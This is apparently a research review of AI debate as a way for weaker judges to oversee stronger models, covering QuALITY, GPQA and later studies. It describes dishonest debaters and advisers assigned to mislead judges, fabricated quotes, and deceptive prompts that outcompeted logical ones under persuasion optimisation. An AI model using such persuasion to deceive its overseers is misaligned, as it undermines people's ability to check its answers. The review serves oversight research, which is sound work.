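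Debaters put their quotations in tags so that a program could verify them, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. The judge could see which quotations had passed and was told to trust only those. With an early version of the instructions, model judges gave unverified quotations as much weight as verified ones, and the checks had no effect until Khan and colleagues rewrote the prompt.

The researchers used best-of-N sampling to make the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In the main tests, GPT-4-Turbo generated 16 candidates for every statement. The researchers paired each candidate with a stock reply in which the opponent merely claimed to have the better answer. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, used as a preference model, then scored each candidate by its confidence in the debater's answer. Like the judge, the preference model had no access to the story. The highest-scoring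 candidate went into the debate.

In one example, the debater had to argue that a story's narrator doesn't see a man called Gorb as a hero. One candidate argument quoted the narrator's curt goodbye to Gorb, and the preference model gave the debater's answer a probability of 99.98%. Another included a line in which the narrator admits to appreciating Gorb's cleverness, and the probability was 95.4%, so the debater used the first. This procedure doesn't use the answer key, so it also helps the debater with the wrong answer choose the most convincing misleading argument.

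### How accurate were the judges?

| Protocol | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the text | 92.5% | Not tested |

The model judge scored about what guessing would give when it had only the question and the options, so it hadn't memorised the stories during training. It reached 92.5% with the full text. Khan and colleagues express the benefit of a protocol as the share of this gap that it closes:

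$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{protocol}} - A_{\text{alone}}}{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{alone}}}$$

Debate closed (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 62% of the gap. Consultancy closed about 13%.

These model results come from the 47 questions of the human test, so an accuracy of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. In a run on 400 questions, which gives firmer evidence, debate again closed about 60% of the gap and beat consultancy with every model judge. Accuracy rose with judge capability in debates but hardly changed in consultancies. This may be because a good judge can compare two cases but can't recover evidence that a lone adviser has left out.

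Khan and colleagues didn't test human judges who had the text. Such judges would probably score above the 89% that careful readers reached on QuALITY's hard questions. The 60% for people judging alone is a rough figure because it comes from a separate run, with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. If judges tended to make the same guess about a given question, the standard error would be close to 10 points, and 60% would be hard to distinguish from chance. The comparison between debate and consultancy is sounder because both used the same questions.

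### The human judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 fluent English speakers through an annotation company and paid them $35 an hour. In the first week, the recruits judged 24 practice questions about magazine articles and saw the correct answer after each one. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about stories, without feedback. The researchers then kept 21 people and dropped those who agreed least with the other judges or whose written explanations were poor. They chose not to select on accuracy, because a supervisor who needs debate wouldn't have an answer key. They later found that ranking the recruits by accuracy would have produced a similar order.

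After five weeks of smaller trials, the 21 judges made 953 judgments on the 47 test questions over four weeks. Debate and consultancy each had a static and an interactive version, and each question was used in all four protocols. In the interactive versions, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. In static debate nobody asked questions, and in static consultancy GPT-4-Turbo questioned the adviser before the human judge read the finished exchange. The software generated a new transcript for every judgment, so two judges with the same question and protocol read different arguments.

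Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in both versions. The difference was clearly significant in the static version (p = 0.001) and narrowly so in the interactive one (p = 0.048). The test had only 47 questions, but it followed seven smaller trials on other questions, and debate did better in every trial that included both protocols. Judges' accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% across the trials and the final test, despite changes to the prompts, the word limits and the method of selecting arguments.

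Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. This surprised Khan and colleagues, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. It also counts against one of Michael and colleagues' explanations for their positive result, which was that their judges could question the debaters. When GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and model judges gave the verdicts, accuracy in debates fell. Neither result rules out a benefit in longer debates, since a judge had only two chances to intervene before the third round ended.

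### Could a supervisor rely on the confident verdicts?

Human judges stated their confidence in steps of five percentage points, up to 95%. In static debates, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions and right on 94% of those. Their overall accuracy was 88%, which implies that they were right on about 77% of the other questions. A supervisor who acted only on the confident verdicts would avoid about two-thirds of the errors but leave 35% of the questions undecided. About four in every hundred questions would still get a confident wrong answer. At every confidence threshold Khan and colleagues set, the verdicts that met it were more accurate in debate than in consultancy.

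The judges were somewhat underconfident in debates, whereas Michael and colleagues had found that judges who were nearly certain were overconfident. Their training may explain some of this difference. Khan and colleagues first showed recruits a score that rewarded honest confidence, but many misread it as a reason to always be as certain as possible. The researchers replaced the score with a calibration exercise that took an hour or two. The 95% cap also prevented the most extreme errors. Model judges, which had no such exercise, were overconfident under every protocol.

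Combining several judges helped more than filtering. When Khan and colleagues added up the confidence that different judges gave each answer and chose the answer with the higher total, accuracy in debates rose to between 95% and 98%, where 98% means one mistake in 47 questions. Each judge had read a different debate, so the method may have corrected careless judging or made up for debates in which the honest side argued badly. Judging errors probably explain part of the gain, because GPT-4-Turbo also improved by about four points in debates when it judged several times and the majority decided. In consultancies, the same procedure slightly lowered its accuracy.

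### Win rates and Elo ratings

Khan and colleagues studied how a judge's accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive, which accuracy with a single set of debaters doesn't show. They needed to measure persuasiveness separately from correctness, so they started with win rates in matches between different debaters. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the win rate is the average over both debates.

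A win rate also depends on the opponent. The Elo system, which comes from chess, solves this by giving every debater a rating on one scale. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the expected win rate of the first is

$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Two debaters with equal Elo ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. Khan and colleagues set the rating of the basic version of Claude 2.1 to zero, and GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling reached 141. GPT-4-Turbo's expected win rate against the basic Claude 2.1 is therefore $1/(1 + 10^{-141/400})$, or about 69%.

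The ratings came from a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of best-of-N sampling or critique-and-refinement, in which another model criticises a draft and the debater revises it. Debaters met opponents of similar strength in four rounds of matches, each on 291 questions, and the ratings were chosen to best fit the observed win rates. The choice of model affected ratings most, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others. Best-of-N raised ratings more than critique-and-refinement did, although GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing further when N went from 16 to 32.

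The ratings also depended on the judge. In one pairing, a version of GPT-3.5-Turbo debated a version of GPT-4-Turbo. The weaker debater won 30% of the time when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged and 18% when GPT-4-Turbo judged. Stronger judges were better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, so the debaters' ratings were more spread out under those judges.

Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to give each debater two ratings, $E^C$ for arguing the correct answer and $E^I$ for arguing the wrong one. If a debater faces a copy of itself, the expected accuracy of the judge depends only on the difference between them:

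$$A_{\text{debate}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

When neither side has an advantage, the judge does no better than chance. An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side.

### Persuasive debaters helped judges, and persuasive advisers misled them

In the tournament, debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, and the advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. Khan and colleagues checked this on 400 separate questions by having each debater argue against a copy of itself, and the judge was right more often when the debater had a higher rating. This was also true for judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, the model whose preferences the selection was meant to satisfy. In consultancy, however, judges became less accurate as advisers became more persuasive.

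Part of the decline in consultancy follows from the way accuracy is defined. Suppose a judge is right with probability $h$ when the adviser is honest and $d$ when the adviser is dishonest. The adviser wins whenever the judge accepts its answer, so with both kinds equally common the win rate is $w = (h + 1 - d)/2$. Accuracy is $A = (h + d)/2$. Adding the two gives

$$A = h + \tfrac{1}{2} - w$$

If an adviser always wins, the judge is right only when the adviser is honest, which is 50% of the time. If judges already believe honest advisers nearly every time, the honest win rate can barely rise, so each further point of overall win rate lowers accuracy by about a point. Optimising advisers to be more persuasive could have made judges more accurate only if it had raised the honest advisers' win rate more than the dishonest advisers'.

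Honest advisers gained less than dishonest ones from sampling many arguments. Khan and colleagues suggest that this is because RLHF has already made models good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones. A dishonest adviser would therefore have more room to improve through sampling, including by finding deceptive approaches that it wouldn't use on its first attempt.

In debates, the correct side's advantage grew as debaters became stronger, even though the same reasoning ought to apply to dishonest debaters. The obvious difference is that a debater faces an opponent, who has also become better at choosing evidence and can show the judge a passage that the dishonest side left out. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotes and longer ones, and they made up fewer quotes. Accurate quotation presumably helps more when the story supports the debater's side.

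Khan and colleagues call this only weak evidence for the original theory, in which truth wins under optimal play. The debaters also differed in more than persuasiveness. GPT-4-Turbo probably understood the stories better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did, which would have helped it find better quotes. Comparing different values of N for the same model avoids this problem, and accuracy still rose with N. But the rise was less clear when a different model, GPT-4-Base, selected the arguments. Some of the benefit therefore came from selecting arguments to suit the judge's taste, which is harder when the judge is a person.

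Human judges' accuracy followed the debaters' ratings only roughly. A later run of 519 judgments used two weaker debaters from the tournament, Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo (rated −60). Human judges were less accurate than in any of the trials with GPT-4 debaters, but they did about equally well with both weaker debaters despite the 139-point gap. People evidently find different things persuasive than the models that produced the ratings do. The first human trial had used GPT-4 without best-of-N, and judges' accuracy was already within the 86% to 92% range. A better model clearly helped human judges, but these trials don't show that picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments did.

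### Why judges got some debates wrong

Judges gave a wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies, 161 times in all. Khan and colleagues read each of these transcripts, along with the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and labelled each failure with one or more causes.

| Cause | Failed debates | Failed consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side chose weak quotes | 67% | 13% |
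| The honest debater didn't answer the opponent's arguments | 26% | Not applicable |
| The correct answer was hard to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| The judge misread the exchange or missed evidence | 25% | 11% |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest adviser | Not applicable | 74% |
| The judge trusted a dishonest adviser without plausible evidence | Not applicable | 14% |

In most failed debates, the honest debater didn't use a passage in the story that would have proved the correct answer or refuted the opponent. Often it repeated a quote it had already used. Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters limited accuracy more than the judges did. Better debaters could find the missed passages, but they would have more trouble when quotes can't easily establish the answer. Some correct answers, for example, are never stated in the story and require a large inference. This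 problem contributed to about a quarter of the failures.

The failed consultancies resembled those Michael and colleagues had described. When the judge asked for contrary evidence and got none, they couldn't tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed.

Of the 16 judges who answered a survey during the trials, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes, and 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies. Model judges did better when they saw only the debaters' quotes than when they also saw the arguments. The experiment is therefore consistent with the null results of Parrish and colleagues, whose judges already had the excerpts and gained nothing from the arguments.

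### The limits of the experiment

Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judge only in having access to the story, whereas a future model may reason better than its supervisor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the judge in the QuALITY experiments as "artificially limited" for this reason. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, call hidden information "a poor proxy for capability asymmetry". They argue that a lie can mislead even a knowledgeable judge if it is too complex for the judge to follow. A lie about a short story's plot is rarely that complex, and one quotation can often expose it.

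The experiment also depended on verified quotes, because a dishonest debater could otherwise invent the plot. Khan and colleagues expect useful forms of debate to need an equivalent, such as experimental data in a debate about physics. They leave open whether the method would work when the evidence is a whole scientific literature instead of a story of about 8,000 tokens. A model may also draw on information from its training that can't be traced to a source, which would be hard for any tool to check.

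A third limitation is that all the debaters had gone through RLHF, which makes models inclined to tell the truth, so Khan and colleagues don't know whether debate would work with models that deceive on purpose. This matters because dishonest debaters sometimes conceded. If they always did, the judge would score 100%, but the protocol would be useless against a model that didn't concede. The researchers tried to reduce concessions by revising the prompts to maximise win rates instead of accuracy. Some debaters still conceded, which may have made debate look a little better than it would with more determined liars. Concessions would have inflated the consultancy results as well.

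### Later experiments on long texts

No full repetition of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 has turned up. The closest is a smaller study, *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025). It also used debates on hard QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge, and Qwen2.5 models of three sizes served as both debaters and judges. The study selected among prompts rather than arguments, starting with 35 short instructions in seven styles, including logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, the prompts competed in debates, the less persuasive half dropped out, and a model wrote new variants of the rest.

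After 20 generations with the smallest model, prompts with higher Elo ratings also led to higher judge accuracy (r = 0.892). This agrees with the main finding of Khan and colleagues, but the evidence is weak because the correlation comes from ten questions and includes a group of deliberately bad prompts that the researchers kept as a control. Including that group widens the range of both measures, which makes a strong correlation easier to get.

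Reedi and colleagues compared selecting prompts for persuasion with selecting them for truth, meaning how often a pair of prompts led the judge to the correct answer. Prompts selected for persuasion usually lost less accuracy on new questions, and were often at least as accurate on them as prompts selected for truth. The largest difference, about 14 percentage points, came from an experiment with only three training questions. With 100 training questions the differences were small, and selecting for truth worked better for the middle-sized model.

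In an example run from Reedi and colleagues, logical prompts led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. The successful deceptive prompts told the debater to claim unmatched expertise and widespread agreement among experts, neither of which is evidence about a story. The published prompts don't mention verified quotes, so the judge may have had little else to base a decision on. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can reward deception. They didn't compare debate with consultancy or with a judge working alone, so their results can't show whether debate helped the judge.

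Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested judges and debaters of varying strength. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger judges did better, while the strength of the debaters made almost no difference. They report similar behaviour on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger judges did better, but in their earlier tournament stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. Engels and colleagues consider no change in accuracy the natural result when both sides improve together. It would still mean that more capable debaters didn't make the judge easier to fool.

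## Does debate help on graduate-level science questions?

On GPQA, the judge sees everything the debaters see but knows less science, whereas in the experiments on stories, the debaters had read a text that the judge hadn't. The main evidence comes from Kenton and colleagues, who ran debates on GPQA and eight other tasks in 2024. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge working alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. On the other tasks, including GPQA, it helped little or not at all.

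### Nine tasks and four judges

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see.

| Task | Questions | Text that only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Hard questions about science fiction stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions of fact | A Wikipedia article |
| GPQA-extractive | Graduate-level science | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
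| GPQA | Graduate-level science | None |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | None |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | None |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic problems | None |
| GSM8KQA | School maths problems, with two short programs as the options | None |
| MMMU | College-level questions with images | None |

Every question had two options. When a dataset supplied more, Kenton and colleagues generally kept the correct answer and one distractor picked at random. For QuALITY, they instead reused questions that Khan and colleagues had paired with the most tempting distractor. A random distractor is often easier to rule out, which helps a judge working alone and leaves less room for debate to improve accuracy.

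Gemini Pro 1.5, Google's strongest model in the experiment, argued in all the main debates and consultancies. Four models judged: Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was the only judge for MMMU. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round both sides wrote at the same time, using at most 150 words. For each turn, the debater wrote four candidate arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. After the last round, the judge gave its answer without writing out any reasoning.

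Advisers in consultancy had the same 150 words per turn as each debater, so their judges read half as much argument as the judges of debates. Khan and colleagues had doubled the adviser's allowance to avoid this. The difference probably matters little, since cutting both protocols from three rounds to one did not significantly change accuracy.

### What the hidden explanation changes

The table lists GPQA twice, once with an explanation that only the debaters can see (the extractive version) and once without. If debate helped equally in both versions, the judge would be benefiting from the debaters' skill at science. If it helped only in the extractive version, debate would mainly be a way to pass information from the explanation to the judge.

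The comparison is imperfect because the experts wrote the explanations to justify the correct answers. The explanations therefore offer very little evidence for the debater defending a wrong answer, whereas a long story usually contains passages that seem to support either side.

A debate from BoolQ shows the problem. The question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. According to the article, the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The debater with the wrong answer quoted that sentence and claimed it made the cystic duct part of the common bile duct. The opponent quoted the same sentence to show that the two are separate, and a judge can see that the opponent is right without knowing any anatomy.

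Debaters also learn the correct answer from the explanation, and they may not otherwise know it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation makes GPQA "much simpler". So if debate helps on GPQA-extractive but not on GPQA, the reason could be that the judge couldn't follow the scientific argument on GPQA or that the debaters had no good argument to give. Letting debaters read the explanation but not quote it would help to separate these possibilities, but Kenton and colleagues didn't test that.

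### How accurate were the judges?

Kenton and colleagues show each judge's accuracy on GPQA and GPQA-extractive only in a chart with 95% confidence intervals, without printed numbers. Their significance tests pool tasks of the same type, so none of the p-values is for GPQA alone. The table below gives their findings on debate compared with the judge alone. The right-hand column covers the five text-only tasks without a hidden text.

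| Judge | Three tasks with a hidden text | Five tasks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better with debate | Better with debate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better with debate | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better with debate | Worse with debate |

On tasks with a hidden text, every judge, even the weak Gemma 7B, was most accurate when it could read the text itself. The three stronger judges were next most accurate with debate, ahead of consultancy and answering alone. Khan and colleagues had found the same order on QuALITY, and these results extend it to a wider group of tasks and different models.

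When no text was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 was the only judge that clearly benefited from debate, and the evidence for that is weak. Kenton and colleagues compared debate with the judge alone for four judges, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.0125 for significance. On the image questions, debate and the judge alone also didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11).

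Debate's lead over consultancy is more consistent. It appeared on all nine tasks, with low p-values for both groups of text-only tasks. The evidence is weakest for the image questions. Kenton and colleagues describe consultancy as significantly worse on these questions in their main text, but name this task as the exception to the low p-values in their appendix.

These results don't rule out a moderate effect on GPQA in either direction. With only 128 questions, the accuracy estimate for a single task is imprecise, and pooled results can hide a change in that task. If debate raised accuracy on GPQA by ten points and had no effect on the other four tasks, the pooled gain would be only two points. A ten-point loss on GPQA would be just as hard to detect.

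### Why a hidden text makes debate look better

A simple model helps to explain the pattern. Suppose a judge would be right with probability $a$ alone. After a debate, it goes by the arguments on a share $s$ of the questions and is right on those with probability $q$. On the rest it relies on its own knowledge. If the two groups of questions are equally hard, its accuracy is

$$A = (1 - s)\,a + s\,q$$

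and its gain over working alone is $s(q - a)$. Debate helps only if the judge is better at picking the winner of the argument than at answering the question. On QuALITY, a judge without the story is close to guessing, so $a$ is about 0.5 and almost any useful evidence helps. If $q$ is 0.65 and the judge always goes by the arguments, it gains 15 points. Now take a subject where the judge alone would be right 75% of the time. If it goes by equally good arguments on half of the questions, it loses five points.

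The same model explains why consultancy does badly when the judge already knows something about the subject. If the consultant is assigned a side at random, a judge that always accepts its answer is right half the time. That is no worse than guessing about a story the judge has never read, but it is less accurate than the judge's own answers on a subject it partly understands.

On the five tasks without a hidden text, two of the judges, Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5, were most accurate alone, less accurate with debate, and least accurate with consultancy. Debate seems to have beaten consultancy for these judges because it lowered their accuracy less.

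A judge's own knowledge also makes single transcripts hard to interpret. In one consultancy on TruthfulQA, the question was when an AI first beat a professional at Go, and the adviser had to defend 1996. The judge asked for the names of the program and its opponent. The adviser named Handtalk, a program from the 1990s, but no opponent, and said records from the period were hard to find. The judge noticed the evasion and chose 2016, the answer marked as correct. The questions may have helped, but the judge and the adviser were both Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judge might have chosen 2016 without asking anything.

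Some failures came from the judge's own reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 12 PrOntoQA debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. Often the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge hadn't used this. In Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, by contrast, the most common problem was that the honest debater had missed the best quote. Twelve transcripts from one artificial task, none of them from GPQA, can't establish a general rule, but they suggest that better debaters won't be enough when the judge has to check reasoning rather than read a quotation.

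### Are models tuned to answer questions and not to judge debates?

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results for two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters, so on questions without a hidden text it had no disadvantage for debate to make up. The two judges in between come closest to the situation that debate is meant for, and only one of them benefited, slightly. This reading is reasonable, although it rests on only two models with differing results.

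Kenton and colleagues remain optimistic about debate, partly because they suspect that the comparison favours the judge answering alone. Developers tune their models to answer questions directly, which is also what users usually expect and what the benchmarks for choosing between tuning methods mostly test. Few models have had much training in deciding between two opposing arguments. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a limited amount of training on judging debates might be enough to make judges more accurate with debate than without it.

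Results on QuALITY give the suggestion some support. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo to give the correct answers on 569 examples from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. This raised its accuracy as a judge to about the level of Claude 2.1 without such training. Its accuracy fell when they also trained it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. Training on correct answers can therefore help a weak model judge debates, at least when the debates depend on quotations from a story.

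Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, however, because the same untrained judges benefited from debates about a hidden text. Perhaps even a model with no practice can easily weigh quotations, but not a disputed step in a chemistry argument. Or perhaps the judges would struggle with the chemistry however much they practiced judging. Training a judge on debates about other subjects and then testing it on GPQA would help distinguish these explanations. A fair comparison would also test the trained judge without debates, since training might improve its accuracy there too.

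Using human judges would be another way to check, because nobody has tuned them on multiple-choice benchmarks. Kenton and colleagues list the lack of human judges as a limitation and recommend a study with them.

### Earlier tests by Khan and colleagues

Before choosing QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate without a hidden text and abandoned it. In one set of tests, GPT-4 argued both sides and judged the debates on ten benchmarks, including MMLU. Debate did worse than a single GPT-4 on every benchmark except TruthfulQA. The baseline for each benchmark was the best score from four ways of prompting the model, such as showing it five worked examples or asking it to reason step by step. Picking the best of four slightly favours the baseline, but a helpful protocol should still win on more than one benchmark in ten.

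Debaters with the wrong answer often conceded in these tests, and changing the prompt didn't stop this. The concessions should have made debate look better than it is, but debate still lost. This may be because a debater that concedes whenever it rates its answer as wrong only shows the judge which answer the model would pick. If the judge is a copy of the same model, it would already pick that answer.

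Khan and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 as the debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than on its own. They suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models, particularly on questions as hard as those in GPQA. Kenton and colleagues ran an experiment close to this later that year.

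Khan and colleagues report their test of debate on GPQA only anecdotally and give no accuracy figures for it. GPT-4 alone had scored above 70% on all the earlier benchmarks, and they thought debate might do better where the judge had more to learn. On GPQA, GPT-4 scored below 40% with four options, even with examples and step-by-step reasoning. But the debaters didn't know enough to argue persuasively, so the debates didn't help the judge.

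By a rough calculation, debaters that score 40% on four-option questions know only about 20% of the answers. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses on the rest, its score is $k + (1-k)/4$, which equals 40% when $k$ is 20%. On the other 80% of questions, neither debater knows which side is right, so neither can reliably expose the other's mistake. The assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie holds only if at least one debater can recognise the lie.

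### Debates on GPQA since 2024

A brief search found no experiment in which people judged AI debates on GPQA. Two later works had models debate these questions, but neither measured how much a weaker judge gains from the debates.

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) ranked five open models by having them debate one another on all 448 GPQA questions, with Llama 4 Scout as the judge. The ranking was consistent, with no cases where one model beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Llama 4 Scout ranked first, winning between 78% and 87% of its debates against each opponent.

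These figures are win rates, not judge accuracy. The judge was also one of the contestants, and models may favour their own writing. Kenton and colleagues suspected a similar bias when their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than expected. A consistent ranking suggests that the judge could tell strong debaters from weak ones on graduate-level science, but it doesn't show whether the judge could identify the correct answers.

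Scale, a company that sells training data to AI developers, claims in an undated post that debate helps it catch wrong answers in that data. Its test sets include GPQA Diamond. For each GPQA Diamond question, separate models wrote a plausible wrong answer with supporting reasoning, and half of the answers in the final test were wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solved each question independently. If they disagreed with each other or with the proposed answer, they debated it, and OpenAI's o3 gave the verdict.

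Scale claims that debate caught a larger share of wrong answers than a single model did, by up to 35 percentage points, on GPQA Diamond and a public set of expert-level questions. Its better-known figure, an increase from 23% to 82%, comes from weaker open models on a private dataset.

The gain in accuracy must be much smaller than these numbers suggest, because the debate system also rejected more correct answers. Scale puts that increase at 29 points on average across its tests. When half of the answers are wrong, the change in accuracy is half the difference between the two:

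$$\Delta A = \tfrac{1}{2}(35 - 29) = 3 \text{ points}$$

This is only an illustration, because 35 is the largest gain and 29 is an average. But it shows that a system can catch many more errors largely by flagging more of everything. Scale accepts the extra false alarms because its priority is to keep bad data from reaching customers.

The comparison is also weak because the debate system included o3, while the single models were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the improvement may have come from adding a third capable model, and testing o3 alone would have shown how much. Since o3 was a leading model, the result is also little evidence about whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters.

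Scale also used its system to give hints to the experts who write its data. Of those who engaged with the hints, 87% changed a wrong answer to the right one. But only 15% of contributors engaged, and they may have been the most willing to reconsider. These were also specialists checking their own answers on a different set of questions, so the result can't replace the missing evidence from people on GPQA.

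### What can GPQA still test?

*GPT-6 Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond. A model with that score misses about eight of the 198 questions, and some of those eight may have doubtful answer keys. Debate therefore has almost no room to improve such a model's accuracy as a judge.

Older or smaller models still make mistakes, but any trained since the questions became public in 2023 may have seen them with their answers. A judge that remembers the answer doesn't need the debate. Testing the judge alone was a useful check for memorised stories on QuALITY, but it is less informative here because a judge that scores well might know the science or might remember the question. Either way, a high baseline leaves debate less room to help.

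The best models now usually answer graduate-level science questions correctly, which is an advantage when they act as debaters. A debater that has only memorised the answer benefits less, because it still has to explain the science to the judge. Memorisation could also lead the debater defending the wrong answer to concede more often.

Most people, meanwhile, know no more graduate-level chemistry than they did in 2023. AI-Radar's scores of 34% for non-experts and 65% for experts are for four options. If people either know the answer or guess, a score of $A_4$ with four options becomes

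$$A_2 = \frac{1 + 2A_4}{3}$$

with two. Non-experts would then score about 56% and experts about 77%. These are rough estimates, because people can often rule out one option without knowing the answer. Still, they show how much room there is. If lay judges reached 80% by reading debates between today's best models, they would be doing better than experts usually do without help.

The experiment would be harder to run now than in 2023. Judges would have to work offline, because a search engine or chatbot may now give them the answer. Doubtful answer keys would also matter more, because two very capable debaters might convince a careful judge that the official answer is wrong, and the judge would then lose a point.

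GPQA can also support a more detailed test than choosing between two answers. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out that most work on oversight has measured only whether the judge reaches the right verdict. A judge might reject a bad solution for a bad reason, and judging that way may not work on harder problems. They assembled five datasets of worked solutions. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and, in most cases, identified the errors in the flawed ones. One dataset, GPQA Diamond Plus, has 396 step-by-step solutions to GPQA Diamond questions, including flawed solutions that experts wrote. Annotators marked 382 of the 396 as reliable.

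Recchia and colleagues tested individual models rather than running debates. They asked each model whether a solution was correct and, if not, where the first mistake was. Some models did better than others across the datasets, so researchers could set up debates with a weaker model as the judge and stronger ones as the debaters. They could then check whether the honest debater had pointed to the real error and whether the judge had understood it.

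This would also reduce the problem of memorised answers. A judge that remembers the right answer can reject any solution that ends with a different one, but it still has to work out where the reasoning went wrong. If judges became less accurate as the questions got harder, the marked errors would help explain why. Recchia and colleagues distinguish between judges finding the debates harder and debaters winning more often with false criticisms. The second case is worse for debate as a training method, because training would then reward models for misleading the judge.

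## When does a weaker judge gain from a debate between stronger models?

Debate may help only certain combinations of judge and debater, which would explain the mixed results on GPQA. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Their evidence comes from programming and logic problems, with mathematics added later, and not from science questions or stories. It supports the requirement about the critic's skill better than the one about checking.

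### A critic who may agree

In these debates, a model called the proposer writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and labels it correct or incorrect. The two then exchange two rounds of statements, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic can agree with the proposer, so neither has to argue against its own assessment. In the main baseline, open consultancy, the proposer explains its solution to the judge without a critic. In a simpler baseline, the judge sees only the solution.

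The code problems are 976 competitive programming tasks from the CodeContests+ dataset, each with hidden tests used to determine whether a program works. The logic problems are 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge always sees the whole problem.

Elasky and colleagues avoid raw accuracy because the proposers were right on 60% to 74% of the problems, so a judge who approved everything would look fairly accurate. They use macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". For each verdict,

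$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of solutions that received the verdict and deserved it, $FP$ the number that received it wrongly, and $FN$ the number that deserved it but received the other one. Macro-F1 is the average of the two $F_1$ scores. If 70% of solutions are correct and a judge approves them all, its accuracy is 70%. Its $F_1$ is 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

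| Debater | Judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1, debate versus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% and 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% and 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% and 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% and 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
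| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% and 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs. For the other two, the data make a gain of more than about three to five points unlikely.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected to the use of macro-F1, which favours judges who give both verdicts about equally often, even if they are guessing. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge who approves a random half scores 0.50, while one who approves a random 90% scores about 0.41, though both are right half the time. If consultancy makes judges approve more often, the metric could create an apparent advantage for debate.

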